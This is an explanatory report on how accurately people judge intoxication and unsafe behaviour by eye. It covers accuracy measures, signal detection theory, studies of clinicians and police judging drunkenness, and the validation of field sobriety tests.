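# How Reliably Human Observers Judge Impairment, Deception and Unsafe Behaviour

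## What does it mean to say that an observer is accurate?

Many institutions depend on people who judge the state or conduct of others without an instrument. Police officers decide at the roadside whether a driver is drunk, jurors and investigators decide whether a witness is lying, and lifeguards and site supervisors watch for conduct that could get someone killed. The spread of AI models has created a related task, reading a model's answer or the transcript (the written record of its conversation or actions) and deciding whether the model was wrong, deceptive or unsafe. In this report, an observer is a person who judges another person from visible or audible signs, and a reviewer is a person who judges the output or recorded actions of an AI model.

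In both tasks, someone watches, listens or reads and then answers yes or no. Researchers can check that answer against the ground truth, which comes from an independent source such as a breath test or a record of who was told to lie. Accuracy is how well the answers match the ground truth, but there are several ways to measure that match, and an observer can do well on one and badly on another. Saying that an officer is "85% accurate" therefore means little unless we know which measure the figure refers to.

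### The four outcomes of a yes-or-no judgement

By convention, the condition the observer is looking for (drunkenness, a lie, an unsafe act) is the positive case and its absence is the negative case. Each judgement then has one of four outcomes, which fit in a two-by-two table. The counts below are for an invented observer who watches 10,000 drivers, half of whom have a blood alcohol concentration (BAC) over the legal limit. BAC is measured in grams per 100 millilitres of blood and written as a percentage.

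| | Over the limit (5,000) | Under the limit (5,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Observer answers "drunk" | 4,000 hits | 500 false alarms |
| Observer answers "sober" | 1,000 misses | 4,500 correct rejections |

The columns give two measures. Sensitivity is the share of truly positive cases that the observer calls positive, here 4,000 of 5,000, or 80%. Specificity is the share of truly negative cases that the observer calls negative, here 4,500 of 5,000, or 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of truly negative cases that the observer calls positive, here the remaining 10%. The top row gives the positive predictive value, the share of positive calls that are right, here 4,000 of 4,500, or 89%. The base rate is the share of all cases that are truly positive, here 50%.

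Sensitivity and positive predictive value are easy to confuse because both fractions have the number of hits as the numerator. A road-safety official who wants to know what share of drunk drivers the officers catch needs the sensitivity. A magistrate with one accused driver needs the positive predictive value, which is how often officers are right when they say "drunk". The same problem arises with medical tests, and Altman and Bland (1994), in *Diagnostic tests 2*, warned doctors that sensitivity and specificity do not by themselves give the probability that a diagnosis is correct.

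### Base rates and percent correct

The missing ingredient is the base rate. Altman and Bland give the formula, with "prevalence" as the medical word for it:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Suppose the invented observer keeps the same 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity but moves to places where fewer people drink and drive. The table shows the results for 10,000 drivers in each place.

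| Base rate | Over the limit | Hits | Under the limit | False alarms | Positive calls that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 500 | 4,000 of 4,500 (89%) |
| 5% | 500 | 400 | 9,500 | 950 | 400 of 1,350 (30%) |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8 | 9,990 | 999 | 8 of 1,007 (0.8%) |

The observer still catches four drunk drivers in five. But sober drivers now outnumber drunk ones so heavily that the 10% of sober drivers wrongly judged drunk outnumber the drunk drivers caught. The same calculation is shorter with the likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate. Here it is 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8, so a positive call multiplies the odds that the driver is drunk by eight, whatever the base rate. Odds of 1 to 1 become 8 to 1, odds of 1 to 19 (a base rate of 5%) become 8 to 19, and odds of 1 to 999 become 8 to 999.

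Altman and Bland show the effect with data from liver scans. Three-quarters of the original patients had an abnormal liver, and 88% of the positive scans were right. If only a quarter of patients had the abnormality, 45% of the positive scans would be right, with the same sensitivity and specificity.

Negative calls become more reliable as the base rate falls. When the invented observer says "sober", the call is right 82% of the time at a base rate of 50% and 98.8% of the time at 5%. An observer with a low positive predictive value can still be useful. At a base rate of 0.1%, the observer narrows 10,000 drivers down to 1,007, including eight of the ten who are over the limit. This could be a reasonable first filter if a breath test follows, but the call is of little use as a verdict on any one of those 1,007 people.

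The most familiar measure, the percentage of all answers that are correct, does not show any of this. For the invented observer it is 85% at a base rate of 50%, 89.5% at 5% and 90% at 0.1%, so it rises slightly while the positive predictive value falls sharply. As Eisenberg explains in *Accuracy and predictive values in clinical decisionmaking*, percent correct is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the base rate. It therefore always lies between the two, and is exactly midway when half of the cases are positive.

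The percentage correct is also hard to interpret without the share of positive cases, because an observer can score well on an unbalanced sample by giving the same answer every time. If 70% of the cases in a study are positive, a person who always answers "positive" scores 70% correct, with a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. At a base rate of 5%, a person who always says "sober" scores 95%, higher than the invented observer, but identifies no drunk drivers. Kane (2013), in *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies*, traced a 94% accuracy figure for police drug examiners to a sample in which 94% of the suspects had drugs in their bodies and the examiners had said "drugs" for every suspect.

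### Discrimination and response bias

Using sensitivity and specificity together avoids that problem, but it still leaves unclear why two observers differ. A second observer with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% would catch more drunk drivers than the first and accuse more sober ones. The second observer may see something that the first does not, or both may see the same signs and the second may simply be more willing to say "drunk".

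Signal detection theory separates the two possibilities. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) sets out its model of a yes-or-no task. Each case gives the observer some amount of evidence, such as how drunk a driver seems. The amount varies among sober drivers and among drunk ones, so the evidence forms two overlapping bell curves, with the curve for drunk drivers further to the right. The observer sets a cut-off, called the criterion, and says "drunk" whenever the evidence exceeds it. Lowering the criterion produces more hits but also more false alarms. An observer can have more hits and fewer false alarms only if the curves are further apart or less spread out.

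The first measure, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in units of their standard deviation. It expresses discrimination, that is, how well the observer separates positive from negative cases whichever answer he or she favours. The second, c, expresses response bias, the leaning towards one answer whatever the evidence. It is the distance of the criterion from the neutral point at which the curves cross. The formulas are:

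d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate is one minus the specificity. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28. For the first observer, then:

d′ = 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12

c = −½ [0.84 + (−1.28)] = 0.22

A d′ of zero means the observer cannot tell the two kinds of case apart, and larger values mean better separation. A positive c means the observer leans towards "no", so this observer is slightly reluctant to say "drunk". The second observer, with the two percentages swapped, has the same d′ of 2.12 but a c of −0.22, so on this model the two tell the cases apart equally well and differ only in how readily they say "drunk".

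The distinction matters in practice because training can improve an observer's ability to tell drunk drivers from sober ones, while an instruction to be more careful can shift the criterion. A third observer with the same d′ and a much stricter criterion, c = 1, would have a sensitivity of about 52% and a specificity of about 98%. At a base rate of 5%, about 58% of this observer's positive calls would be right, compared with 30% for the first observer, but almost half of the drunk drivers would be missed. Instructions and consequences can both shift a criterion. Stanislaw and Todorov cite research on juries in which the wording of the instruction on reasonable doubt changed jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell guilty from innocent defendants.

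"Sensitivity" here means the hit rate, as it does in medicine, although in the signal detection literature it usually means d′. Some authors also omit the minus sign from the formula for c, which reverses its meaning. A more serious problem is that d′ is independent of response bias only if both curves are normal and equally wide, and researchers cannot test whether they are if they collect only yes-or-no answers.

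Researchers can partly avoid this problem by asking for graded answers, such as a rating from 1 to 6. Each step on the scale serves as a possible criterion, and plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at each step gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve is the probability that the observer, given one positive and one negative case side by side, would pick out the positive one. Guessing gives an area of 0.5 and perfect performance gives 1. If the assumptions behind d′ hold, the invented observer's area is about 0.93.

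### Agreement between judges, and what the ground truth measures

Where researchers have no ground truth, they often report inter-rater agreement, which is how often different judges give the same answer. High agreement does not show that the answers are right. Two officers who both take red eyes as a sign of drinking will agree about sober drivers whose eyes are red from tiredness or hay fever, and both will be wrong. Agreement can also be high by chance when one answer is much more common than the other. Two people who each call a random 5% of drivers drunk, without looking at any of them, will agree in about 90% of cases.

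Fields that rely on ratings have repeatedly found that raters can agree without being accurate. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal*, a critical review, found that raters agreed closely but that scores clustered at the lenient end, and concluded that reliability coefficients cannot serve as evidence of accuracy. In *Freely accessible large language models for parent education in pediatric immune thrombocytopenia*, three experts who rated chatbot answers agreed perfectly in six domains, but the researchers advised caution, partly because nearly all of the scores clustered at the top of the scale.

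*Inter-rater agreement of comorbid DSM-IV personality disorders in substance abusers* argues that if a patient seems paranoid to two different clinicians, this is some indication that the patient really behaves that way. The argument is reasonable but limited, and it is strongest when the judges work from different evidence and have not learned the same rules of thumb. The paper also acknowledges that two raters may agree for another reason, such as a general impression of disorder. Disagreement is more informative, because when two observers give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. A pair who disagree in 30% of cases therefore cannot average better than 85% correct, and they may do worse, since both can be wrong when they agree.

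The ground truth itself needs scrutiny, because it is often a proxy for what people care about. A breath test measures alcohol, but the danger on the road comes from impairment. *Discrepancy between self-reported intoxication and psychomotor vigilance task performance after alcohol intake* notes that the acute effects of alcohol vary markedly between people even after the same dose. Heavy drinkers with a high tolerance can hold a conversation at a BAC that would leave others unconscious. An observer who passes such a driver as sober is wrong according to the breath test, but a study that measures only BAC cannot show whether the observer also misjudged visible impairment.

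An imperfect ground truth can make an observer's score too low or too high. If the ground truth is wrong in a random 10% of cases, a flawless observer will appear to be only 90% correct. If its errors coincide with the observer's, the score will be too high. The risk of an inflated score is greatest when the ground truth is someone's opinion, such as an expert's label on an AI model's answer, because the score then measures agreement rather than accuracy.

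### How the choice of cases changes the score

In practice, sensitivity and specificity depend on which positive and negative cases the researchers choose. The arithmetic above holds them constant as the base rate changes, and introductory texts tend to treat them as fixed properties of a test; *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* calls them "inherently stable", with a brief caveat. But drunkenness and danger are matters of degree, and Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, point out that errors concentrate among cases close to the cut-off. Their example is a pregnancy test, which would appear more accurate in an antenatal clinic, where most women are either plainly pregnant or very probably not, than in the wider community, where some are in the first weeks of pregnancy.

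To see the size of the effect, suppose the invented observer catches 95% of drivers who are very drunk and 65% of those just over the limit. If half of the drivers over the limit fall into each group, the average is still 80%. Suppose also that half of the legal drivers have drunk nothing and half have had a drink or two, and that the observer correctly passes 98% of the first group and 82% of the second, which averages 90%. A study that recruits only the very drunk and the completely sober will report a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%, and d′ will rise from 2.12 to 3.70. Someone applying those figures to a road where 5% of drivers are over the limit would expect 71% of positive calls to be right, but with the full mix of drivers the true figure is still 30%.

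Usher-Smith and colleagues found a similar gap by simulation. A fifth of the population was ill in both cases, but the test's sensitivity was 85% when the underlying trait followed a single bell curve and 98% when it fell into two well-separated groups. Its specificity was 95% in the first case and 99% in the second. They recommend that researchers draw their subjects from the population in which they mean to use the test, and report how severe the cases were. For a study of drunkenness, that means reporting the spread of BACs on both sides of the limit, because readers can't tell from the number of "intoxicated" and "sober" subjects how many were hard to judge.

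## How well can people recognise intoxication just by looking and listening?

Doctors, police officers and bar staff often have to decide whether someone is drunk before anyone has taken a breath or blood sample. Even in hospitals, which have tests, an unaided judgement usually comes first, because staff tend to test only patients they already suspect. *Recognising intoxication in healthcare* (Smith, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reviews about fifty years of research on such judgements. The figures below for individual studies come from that review unless otherwise noted.

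Most of these studies compared an observer's opinion with a measured BAC. Hospital researchers usually give blood alcohol in milligrams per decilitre, and 100 mg/dL equals a BAC of 0.10%. The usual limit for drivers is 0.08% in the United States, 0.05% in Australia and 0.03% in Japan.

### Detection rises with the amount of alcohol

Four studies give results at several levels of drinking. In Finland, Honkanen (1977) compared the BACs of 1,012 injured patients with the signs of drinking emergency doctors had recorded, on a scale from a minus to three pluses. Carroll (1988) showed 32 alcohol and mental health counsellors a video of one person at different BACs. Compton (1985) gave 75 people measured amounts of alcohol. Police officers who had been given some guidance on what to look for then judged them at a simulated roadside checkpoint. Brick and Carpenter (2001) showed 42 police officers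 12 videos of people who were all at or above the American limit. The table gives the share of judgements that were correct.

| Study | No alcohol | Low or moderate BAC | High BAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honkanen: doctors, in person | – | 11% (BAC 0.01–0.05%); 28% (BAC 0.06–0.10%) | 54% (BAC 0.11–0.15%); 77% (BAC above 0.26%) |
| Carroll: counsellors, video | 62% | 34% (moderate BAC) | nearly all (BAC 0.15%) |
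| Compton: police, in person | 47% | about 70% (BAC 0.05–0.10%) | 87% (BAC 0.10–0.15%) |
| Brick and Carpenter: police, video | – | "low" (BAC up to 0.13%) | 56% (BAC 0.15–0.16%) |

The doctors in Honkanen's study missed half of the patients who had alcohol in their blood. Some of these misses are excusable, since a patient with a BAC of 0.03% may show no noticeable signs. But the doctors also missed almost half of the patients at 0.11–0.15%, which is harder to excuse because these patients were well over any of the driving limits above.

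In Carroll's study, counsellors judged the person on the video to be intoxicated 38% of the time when that person was sober and about 34% of the time when the person was moderately drunk. Their ability to discriminate between the two states (d′) was roughly zero, but at a blood alcohol concentration of 0.15% nearly all of them could see that something was wrong. The video showed only one person, so the result may depend a good deal on how that person behaves after drinking.

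Observers watching a video also cannot smell alcohol. *Police Decision-Making in the Absence of Evidence-Based Guidelines* (Pettersson, Bergquist and Hagsand, 2022) describes an American video study, apparently Brick and Carpenter's, in which police officers could not reliably tell whether a person had drunk at all until the person's alcohol level passed 0.15%. The American researchers thought the missing smell was part of the reason. Compton's officers, who met their subjects in person, did much better at similar levels, although they also had guidance and a different task.

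In an experiment that appears to contradict this pattern, Langenbucher and Nathan (1983) asked 76 police officers, bar staff and students to estimate how intoxicated four people were, at BACs of 0.00%, 0.05% and 0.10%. Only about a quarter of the estimates were right, mostly those for sober subjects, and accuracy fell as BAC rose. But the highest BAC tested was below the level at which observers in most of the other studies began to do well. When drinking barely shows, observers who assume that people are sober will judge only the sober ones correctly.

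All of the driving limits fall within this difficult range, so an observer who can pick out a very drunk person with some confidence may do little better than guess when judging whether a driver is just over or just under the limit.

Estimates of how much someone has drunk are also imprecise. Olson and colleagues had emergency doctors and nurses estimate the BACs of 384 patients, and the estimates had a correlation of 0.51 with the measured values. Hack and colleagues (2014) found a correlation of 0.49 for nurses' judgements of 293 patients. In both studies, the estimates accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in BAC.

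Marco and colleagues (2023) reported that clinicians at an American trauma centre overestimated BAC by an average of 17.4 mg/dL, or about 0.017%. This average understates the typical size of their errors because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. Their estimates were on average 28 mg/dL too high for patients who came by ambulance and 15 mg/dL too low for those who walked in. For patients with no alcohol in their blood, some estimates were as high as 350 mg/dL, a level that would suggest a medical emergency.

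### False alarms, and why doctors and police differ

Mahler and colleagues (2010) had emergency doctors class 153 trauma patients as sober or intoxicated, with a blood alcohol level of 0.08% as the dividing line. The doctors correctly classed 96% of the patients above the line as intoxicated, but only 32% of those below it as sober. Smith and colleagues give inconsistent figures for this study; the figures above match the account by ALiEM, an educational website for emergency doctors.

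On the signal detection model, those two percentages correspond to a d′ of about 1.3 and a criterion (c) of about −1.1. The doctors could tell the two groups apart to some degree, but they were so inclined to judge patients intoxicated that this verdict multiplied the odds of a patient being over the threshold by only 1.4. There is a reason for this bias in an emergency department, because a doctor who sends a drunk patient home too early may be responsible for a death, while a patient wrongly kept for observation mostly loses time. The bias becomes dangerous when staff put a patient's symptoms down to drink and delay treatment.

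Mahler's task was also hard because, according to ALiEM, all the patients had been drinking, so the "sober" ones had some alcohol in their blood but were under 0.08%. Marco and colleagues looked at patients with no alcohol in their blood, and clinicians gave a positive estimate for 18 of 107, a false-alarm rate of 17%.

Experiments have produced more false alarms than that, even for people who had drunk nothing. *Developing a standardized measurement of alcohol intoxication* (Benoit et al., 2017) showed emergency clinicians videos of volunteers filmed before and after drinking. When asked to answer yes or no, the clinicians judged 59% of the completely sober subjects to be intoxicated. Compton's officers were wrong about 53% of sober subjects and Carroll's counsellors about 38%. Observers in a study of intoxication probably expect to see drunk people, and this expectation alone could make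 them more willing to call someone intoxicated.

Police at real checkpoints, by contrast, seem to err towards judging drivers sober. Wells and colleagues (1997) studied 9,017 drivers at 156 American checkpoints, where officers held a brief interview and could use the Standardized Field Sobriety Test (SFST), a set of eye-movement, walking and balance tests. The officers detained fewer than 40% of the drivers with a BAC above 0.08%. A quarter of the drivers they detained on suspicion of drinking had a BAC under 0.05%.

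That last figure is a share of the drivers the police detained, whereas a false-alarm rate is a share of all drivers with a BAC under 0.05%. The false-alarm rate must have been far below 25%, because few of the drivers who pass through a checkpoint have drunk much. Even if one driver in ten had a BAC of 0.05% or more and the police detained every one of them, the drivers detained by mistake would have made up less than 4% of all those under 0.05%.

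Compton's officers caught about 90% of intoxicated subjects in a simulated checkpoint, and Wells's officers caught fewer than 40% in real ones. An officer at a real checkpoint has a queue of cars, expects most drivers to be sober and must justify detaining anyone, all of which would raise the amount of evidence the officer needs before judging a driver drunk. These conditions are a more likely explanation for the difference than eyesight. The two studies also differed in the drivers' BACs and in the guidance officers had, so the data do not show how much each factor contributed. Neither percentage can serve as a general figure for how well police recognise drunk drivers.

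### Tolerance, illness and injury

Tolerance can hide the usual signs in heavy drinkers, even at a BAC that Smith and colleagues warn would kill someone who rarely drinks. The largest body of evidence on this comes from Slovakia, where a single psychiatrist checked 1,277 patients with alcohol use disorder for a standard list of signs (Okruhlica and Slezakova, 2013). Among the patients with alcohol in their blood, 43% showed no signs. Even above a BAC of 0.2%, more than a fifth showed none. Of the patients who did show signs, 21% had no detectable alcohol.

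Tolerance also affects estimates in ordinary emergency departments. According to ALiEM's summary of Olson's findings, staff overestimated BAC in people who were not chronic drinkers and underestimated it in those who were. Patients' own estimates are unreliable too, because people tend to overestimate their intoxication at low BACs and underestimate it above about 0.15%.

Several illnesses cause slurred speech, confusion or an unsteady walk without alcohol. REBEL EM's *Managing the Patient with Alcohol Intoxication*, a guide for emergency doctors, advises them to consider infection, abnormal blood salt levels, kidney failure, high blood ammonia and disease or injury inside the skull when a confused patient denies drinking. It adds that a positive alcohol test does not rule these conditions out, since a person can be drunk and also have a head injury.

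NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, reports that staff in one emergency department presumed 29,322 adults were drunk over five years, and that 1,875 of them (6%) had a negative breath test. The staff were right at most 94% of the time, which is a high positive predictive value, but they still misjudged about one patient a day. Most of the patients with negative tests did well anyway. The 94% doesn't account for drunk patients whom nobody suspected.

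Injury makes drunkenness harder to recognise. Gentilello (1999), in *Detection of acute alcohol intoxication and chronic alcohol dependence*, compared doctors' and nurses' opinions with blood tests in 462 trauma patients. Physicians missed 23% of the patients with a BAC above 0.10%, and a third of those who were severely injured, on a breathing tube or under drugs that paralyse the muscles. These patients cannot slur or stagger, so staff lose most of the signs they would normally use.

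Gentilello also described the specificity as poor. In Gentilello's abstract, the 26% figure refers to patients whom staff wrongly took for alcoholics, which is a judgement about long-term drinking rather than intoxication on arrival, but Smith and colleagues report it as the share of sober patients wrongly judged to be intoxicated.

Gentilello's study used blood tests, so it could include unconscious patients. Studies that use breath tests miss many of these patients. In *Alcohol use in the prehospital setting*, a mobile emergency unit treated 258 patients but could test only 82. The most common reason a patient went untested was that they were not conscious enough to blow. Observers in breath-test studies may therefore appear more accurate than they would be with the full range of patients.

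Conversely, alcohol can obscure an injury. Sturm, Hörauf and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of alcohol on prehospital diagnostics and therapy of injured patients*, matched German trauma patients with a blood alcohol level above 0.1% to similar patients with none. According to Respiratory Therapy, a trade magazine, emergency crews misdiagnosed some of the intoxicated patients' injuries and gave these patients less treatment before they reached hospital, though their mortality was no higher. The magazine gives two possible explanations, which the comparison cannot separate: clinicians' bias against drunk patients and the difficulty of telling the effects of alcohol from those of an injury.

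### Appearance, age and sex

Gentilello found that, among patients with no alcohol in their blood, staff were more likely to suspect drinking if the patient was young, male, uninsured or poor, or looked dishevelled. Gentilello had expected race to matter too, but the abstract does not list it among the significant characteristics.

These suspicions had some statistical basis. In *Behavioral correlates and staff recognition of alcohol use* (1990), a study of 242 trauma admissions, a third of the patients were intoxicated, and these patients were more likely than the others to be young and male. A doctor who therefore suspects young men more readily will catch more of those who are drunk, but will also wrongly suspect more sober young men and miss more drunk older women. Dishevelment is a particularly weak sign in a trauma unit, where many patients have just been in a crash or a fight.

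Marco and colleagues found no such pattern in 2023. The accuracy of the clinicians' estimates did not vary with the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or type of insurance. A simpler explanation than a change in attitudes since the 1990s, though that is possible, is that the two studies tested different things. Gentilello examined which sober patients staff wrongly suspected, while Marco and colleagues compared the errors in BAC estimates across all patients. Staff wrongly suspected only 18 sober patients in the 2023 study, so it had little chance of detecting the kind of bias Gentilello described. Accuracy did vary with whether the patient had arrived by ambulance. Clinicians may treat arrival by ambulance as a sign of heavy drinking, much as they treated untidy clothes in the earlier study.

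### Experience and profession

Most of the studies that compared junior with senior staff, or one profession with another, found no clear difference in accuracy. Carroll's counsellors did not consistently improve with years in the job. Gentilello found that doctors and nurses were about equally accurate whatever their experience, and in Marco's study medical students estimated BAC about as well as senior physicians.

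The exception is in Langenbucher and Nathan's experiment, where police officers with both extensive training and field experience did better than the rest. Bar staff showed no such advantage, even though they regularly see drunk people at work.

Feedback may explain the difference. A doctor who thinks a patient is sober usually orders no test, so missed cases go undiscovered. A bartender never finds out a customer's BAC, and so discovers neither misses nor false alarms. A police officer who stops a suspected drunk driver often sees a breath-test result within minutes. None of the studies tested this, but it would explain why years of exposure improve accuracy so little when nobody measures the outcome.

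### Recognising drunkenness and acting on it

An observer may recognise that someone is drunk and do nothing about it. In the 1990 study of trauma admissions, staff recognised intoxication in a high proportion of cases but referred only about 7% of the intoxicated patients to alcohol treatment. The referral rate therefore greatly understated how often staff recognised intoxication.

The clearest evidence on this distinction comes from bars in Stockholm. Swedish law forbids serving alcohol to people who are obviously drunk, and researchers have repeatedly sent sober actors into licensed premises to see whether staff obey it. A panel that included bar staff, police and licensing officers trained the actors to stagger, slur their speech and appear to have trouble fixing their gaze, then order a beer (Elgán, Andréasson and Gripenberg, 2024, *Long-term effects of an alcohol prevention program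 at licensed premises*). The researchers filmed training sessions in each round to keep the actors looking equally drunk, and an observer sat near the bar to watch each attempt.

| Year | Attempts | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 92 | 5% |
| 1999 | 103 | 47% |
| 2001 | 100 | 70% |
| 2016 | 146 | 76.7% |

The act was the same throughout, so the signs cannot have become easier to see. After the first round, however, Stockholm began to train bar staff in responsible serving, including recognising stages of intoxication and managing conflict. The licensing board also raised its inspections from about 1,600 in 1997 to more than 4,000 in 2016. Most of the 95% of bar staff who served a staggering, slurring customer in 1996 probably noticed his condition and served him anyway, because refusing meant an argument and a lost sale, while breaking the law had few consequences.

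The experiment can't separate the effect of better recognition from that of greater willingness to refuse, because the training covered both. At first the researchers offered it only in the northern part of the city centre, but by 1999 refusals had risen equally in the southern part, the intended comparison area. They attributed this to trained staff changing jobs, although other changes across the city could have had the same effect. Earlier research had found that training alone did little to change how staff served alcohol, which suggests that inspections and pressure from the licensing board mattered.

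There is also no false-alarm rate, because nobody sent in actors behaving soberly, or tired or disabled customers who might look drunk, to see how often staff refused them by mistake. The 76.7% refusal rate is therefore a kind of sensitivity for one extreme and very visible case, and cannot be compared directly with hospital detection rates.

Pettersson and colleagues had 43 Swedish police officers and recruits watch films in which an actor played a witness to a crime who was sober, moderately drunk (0.10%) or highly drunk (0.15%). On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated her intoxication at an average of 2.4 when she played sober, 2.7 when moderately drunk and 5.1 when highly drunk. The difference between the sober and moderate versions was not statistically significant, though a separate group of 114 officers and recruits did tell the two apart by a small margin. Students who estimated the witness's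 breath alcohol gave the sober version an average of 0.08%.

The drunkenness was acted, so these results depend on how well the actor captured each level. Participants were as willing to interview the moderately drunk witness as the sober one, but much less willing to interview the highly drunk one. Research on memory suggests that witnesses are often reliable up to a blood alcohol level of about 0.10% and less so beyond it. To apply that finding without a breath test, an officer has to judge the level accurately in the range where observers do worst.

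### Drugs other than alcohol

With other drugs, the observer has to judge which drug the person has taken as well as whether they are intoxicated. West and colleagues (2008) asked emergency doctors in Australia to name the drug responsible in 103 patients with suspected drug-related problems, and checked their answers against blood tests. The doctors correctly named at least one drug in 78% of cases. They recognised 97% of cases involving GHB, a sedative, but only 61% of those involving amphetamines and 46% of those involving opiates. They correctly identified 75% of the patients who had taken more than one drug, and 85% of those who had not.

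Heyerdahl and colleagues (2008) found weaker results among 665 poisoned patients in Norway, where the doctors' assessment matched the laboratory's findings in 45% of cases. Sensitivity was 63% for benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives), 56% for opiates, 38% for ecstasy and 14% for cannabis. Taylor and colleagues (1985) audited 76 requests for drug tests in the United States and found that the doctors had named the right drug in 32% of patients.

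In West's study the doctors could use everything except the laboratory results, including what the patient or an ambulance crew told them, so the 78% figure does not measure looking and listening alone. All the patients were already under suspicion, and the doctors knew that researchers were studying their judgements. Smith and colleagues therefore think the study overstates how well doctors would do in everyday practice.

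The low figure for cannabis may have a different cause. Urine and saliva tests can detect some drugs days after use, or weeks after in heavy users, when the person is no longer intoxicated. A doctor who sees no sign of cannabis in such a patient is counted as having missed it, even though the patient may have shown no signs.

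## Do standardised tests and checklists make the judgement reliable?

Unaided judgements of drunkenness tend to err in opposite directions in hospitals and at checkpoints. One remedy is to give every suspect the same tasks and every observer the same scoring rules. American police have done this since 1981 with the Standardized Field Sobriety Test (SFST), and medical researchers have devised checklists for emergency departments.

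### The three field sobriety tests

The officer gives three short tests and counts "clues", the police term for a listed error or physical sign. If the clues on a test reach a cut-off, the officer takes this as evidence that the driver's BAC is over the limit.

| Test | What the driver does | Clues | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal gaze nystagmus | Follows a slowly moving pen or light with the eyes | In each eye: no smooth pursuit; distinct jerking when the eye is turned fully to the side; jerking that starts within 45 degrees of centre (six in all) | 4 |
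| Walk-and-turn | Takes nine heel-to-toe steps along a line, turns and walks back | Loses balance during the instructions; starts too soon; stops; misses heel-to-toe; steps off the line; uses arms to balance; turns wrongly; takes the wrong number of steps | 2 |
| One-leg stand | Holds one foot about six inches off the ground for 30 seconds while counting aloud | Sways; uses arms to balance; hops; puts the foot down | 2 |

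Nystagmus is an involuntary jerking of the eyes. Many sober people show a little of it when they look as far sideways as they can, but alcohol makes it stronger and brings it on at a smaller angle. The other two tests divide the driver's attention. In pilot work reported in *Development and Field Test of Psychophysical Tests for DWI Arrest*, Tharp, Burns and Moskowitz (1981) found that drunk people could usually hold the heel-to-toe position or listen to the instructions, but not both.

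Some sober people also do badly on the tests. Tharp and colleagues warned that people over 65 and people with back, leg or middle-ear problems have difficulty with both balance tests. They estimated that about 3% of the population show early jerking of the eyes without having drunk alcohol.

The cut-offs were originally meant to indicate a BAC of at least 0.10%, which was then the usual American limit. When states began to lower the limit to 0.08%, researchers kept the same number of clues but changed the BAC they were supposed to indicate.

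### The laboratory trial of 1981

Burns and Moskowitz had chosen the three tests in 1977 from a longer list, after ten police officers tried them on 238 volunteers. The officers correctly classified 76% of the volunteers as above or below a blood alcohol level of 0.10%. A statistical analysis suggested that the best use of the same scores would have raised this to 83%, which later accounts sometimes give as the actual result.

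Tharp and colleagues then standardised the instructions and scoring and ran a second laboratory trial with 297 volunteers, about half of whom returned for a second session. The volunteers drank orange juice, either plain or with enough vodka to bring their BAC to about 0.05%, 0.11% or 0.15%. Ten officers tested them and estimated their BACs. In 81% of 441 tests, the officers correctly judged whether the volunteer's BAC was below 0.10%. But most volunteers were below 0.10%, so an officer who said "under" every time would have been right in 72% of tests. The officers correctly identified 64% of those at or above 0.10% and 88% of those below it.

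Besides using the three tests, the officers also asked the volunteers how much they had drunk and how drunk they felt, and had them blow into their hands to check for the smell of alcohol. The answers could mislead, since light drinkers given plain orange juice sometimes insisted they were too drunk to drive. In the first session, officers would have arrested 11% of the people who had received no alcohol.

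The accuracy of the eye test depends a lot on who scores it. Tharp and colleagues used a simple device to measure the angle at which each volunteer's eyes began to jerk. A statistical rule based on this angle classified 88% of volunteers correctly, better than the officers did with all three tests, their questions and the smell of drink. The officers judged the angle by eye, and the correlation between their estimates and the device's measurements ranged from 0.72 for the best officer to 0.23 for the worst. Officers who judged the angle more accurately also tended to classify more volunteers correctly.

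Experience was a poor guide to accuracy. The most accurate officer, who scored 94%, had stopped about 8,000 suspected drunk drivers. But an officer who had stopped 10,000 scored 78%, and one who had stopped five scored 77%.

A trained observer scored each volunteer alongside the officer. Their total scores had a correlation of 0.78 in the first session and 0.86 in the second, which is good agreement for tests of this kind. The correlation fell to 0.57 for the total score and 0.34 for the walk-and-turn when a different officer tested the same person at the same dose on another day. Some of that drop may be because the person performed differently the second time.

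The 1981 project also included a field test, in which Los Angeles County sheriff's deputies filled in forms for 3,128 traffic stops. They tended to make more arrests after training. Tharp and colleagues could not measure accuracy properly, because the deputies tested few of the drivers they stopped and the blood and urine results came from a biased sample of those they arrested. However, anonymous breath tests of released drivers showed that many who had been drinking never received a sobriety test, so no scoring rule could have identified them.

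### Colorado and San Diego

Two studies in the 1990s compared officers' roadside decisions with measured BACs. Burns and Anderson (1995) had results for 234 drivers in Colorado and used a limit of 0.05%. According to *Validation of the Standardized Field Sobriety Test Battery* (Stuster and Burns, 1998), 93% of the Colorado decisions to arrest, 64% of the decisions to release and 86% of all decisions were correct. The first two figures are predictive values, and the three together imply a sensitivity of roughly 90% and a specificity of roughly 75%.

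Stuster and Burns ran the San Diego study for the federal road-safety agency, and it produced the most often quoted figure for the SFST. Seven officers from the city's specialist alcohol unit took part between May and November 1996. All had worked in the traffic division for at least three years before joining the unit, and Burns, who had helped develop the tests, gave them a four-hour refresher course. The officers tested drivers who showed some sign of having drunk, wrote down an estimate of each driver's BAC, decided whether to make an arrest, and only then gave a breath test. One of the 298 drivers refused every chemical test. The table compares the other 297 with the 441 laboratory tests of 1981.

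| | Laboratory, 1981 (0.10%) | San Diego, 1998 (0.08%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 80 | 210 |
| Misses | 45 | 4 |
| False alarms | 38 | 24 |
| Correct rejections | 278 | 59 |
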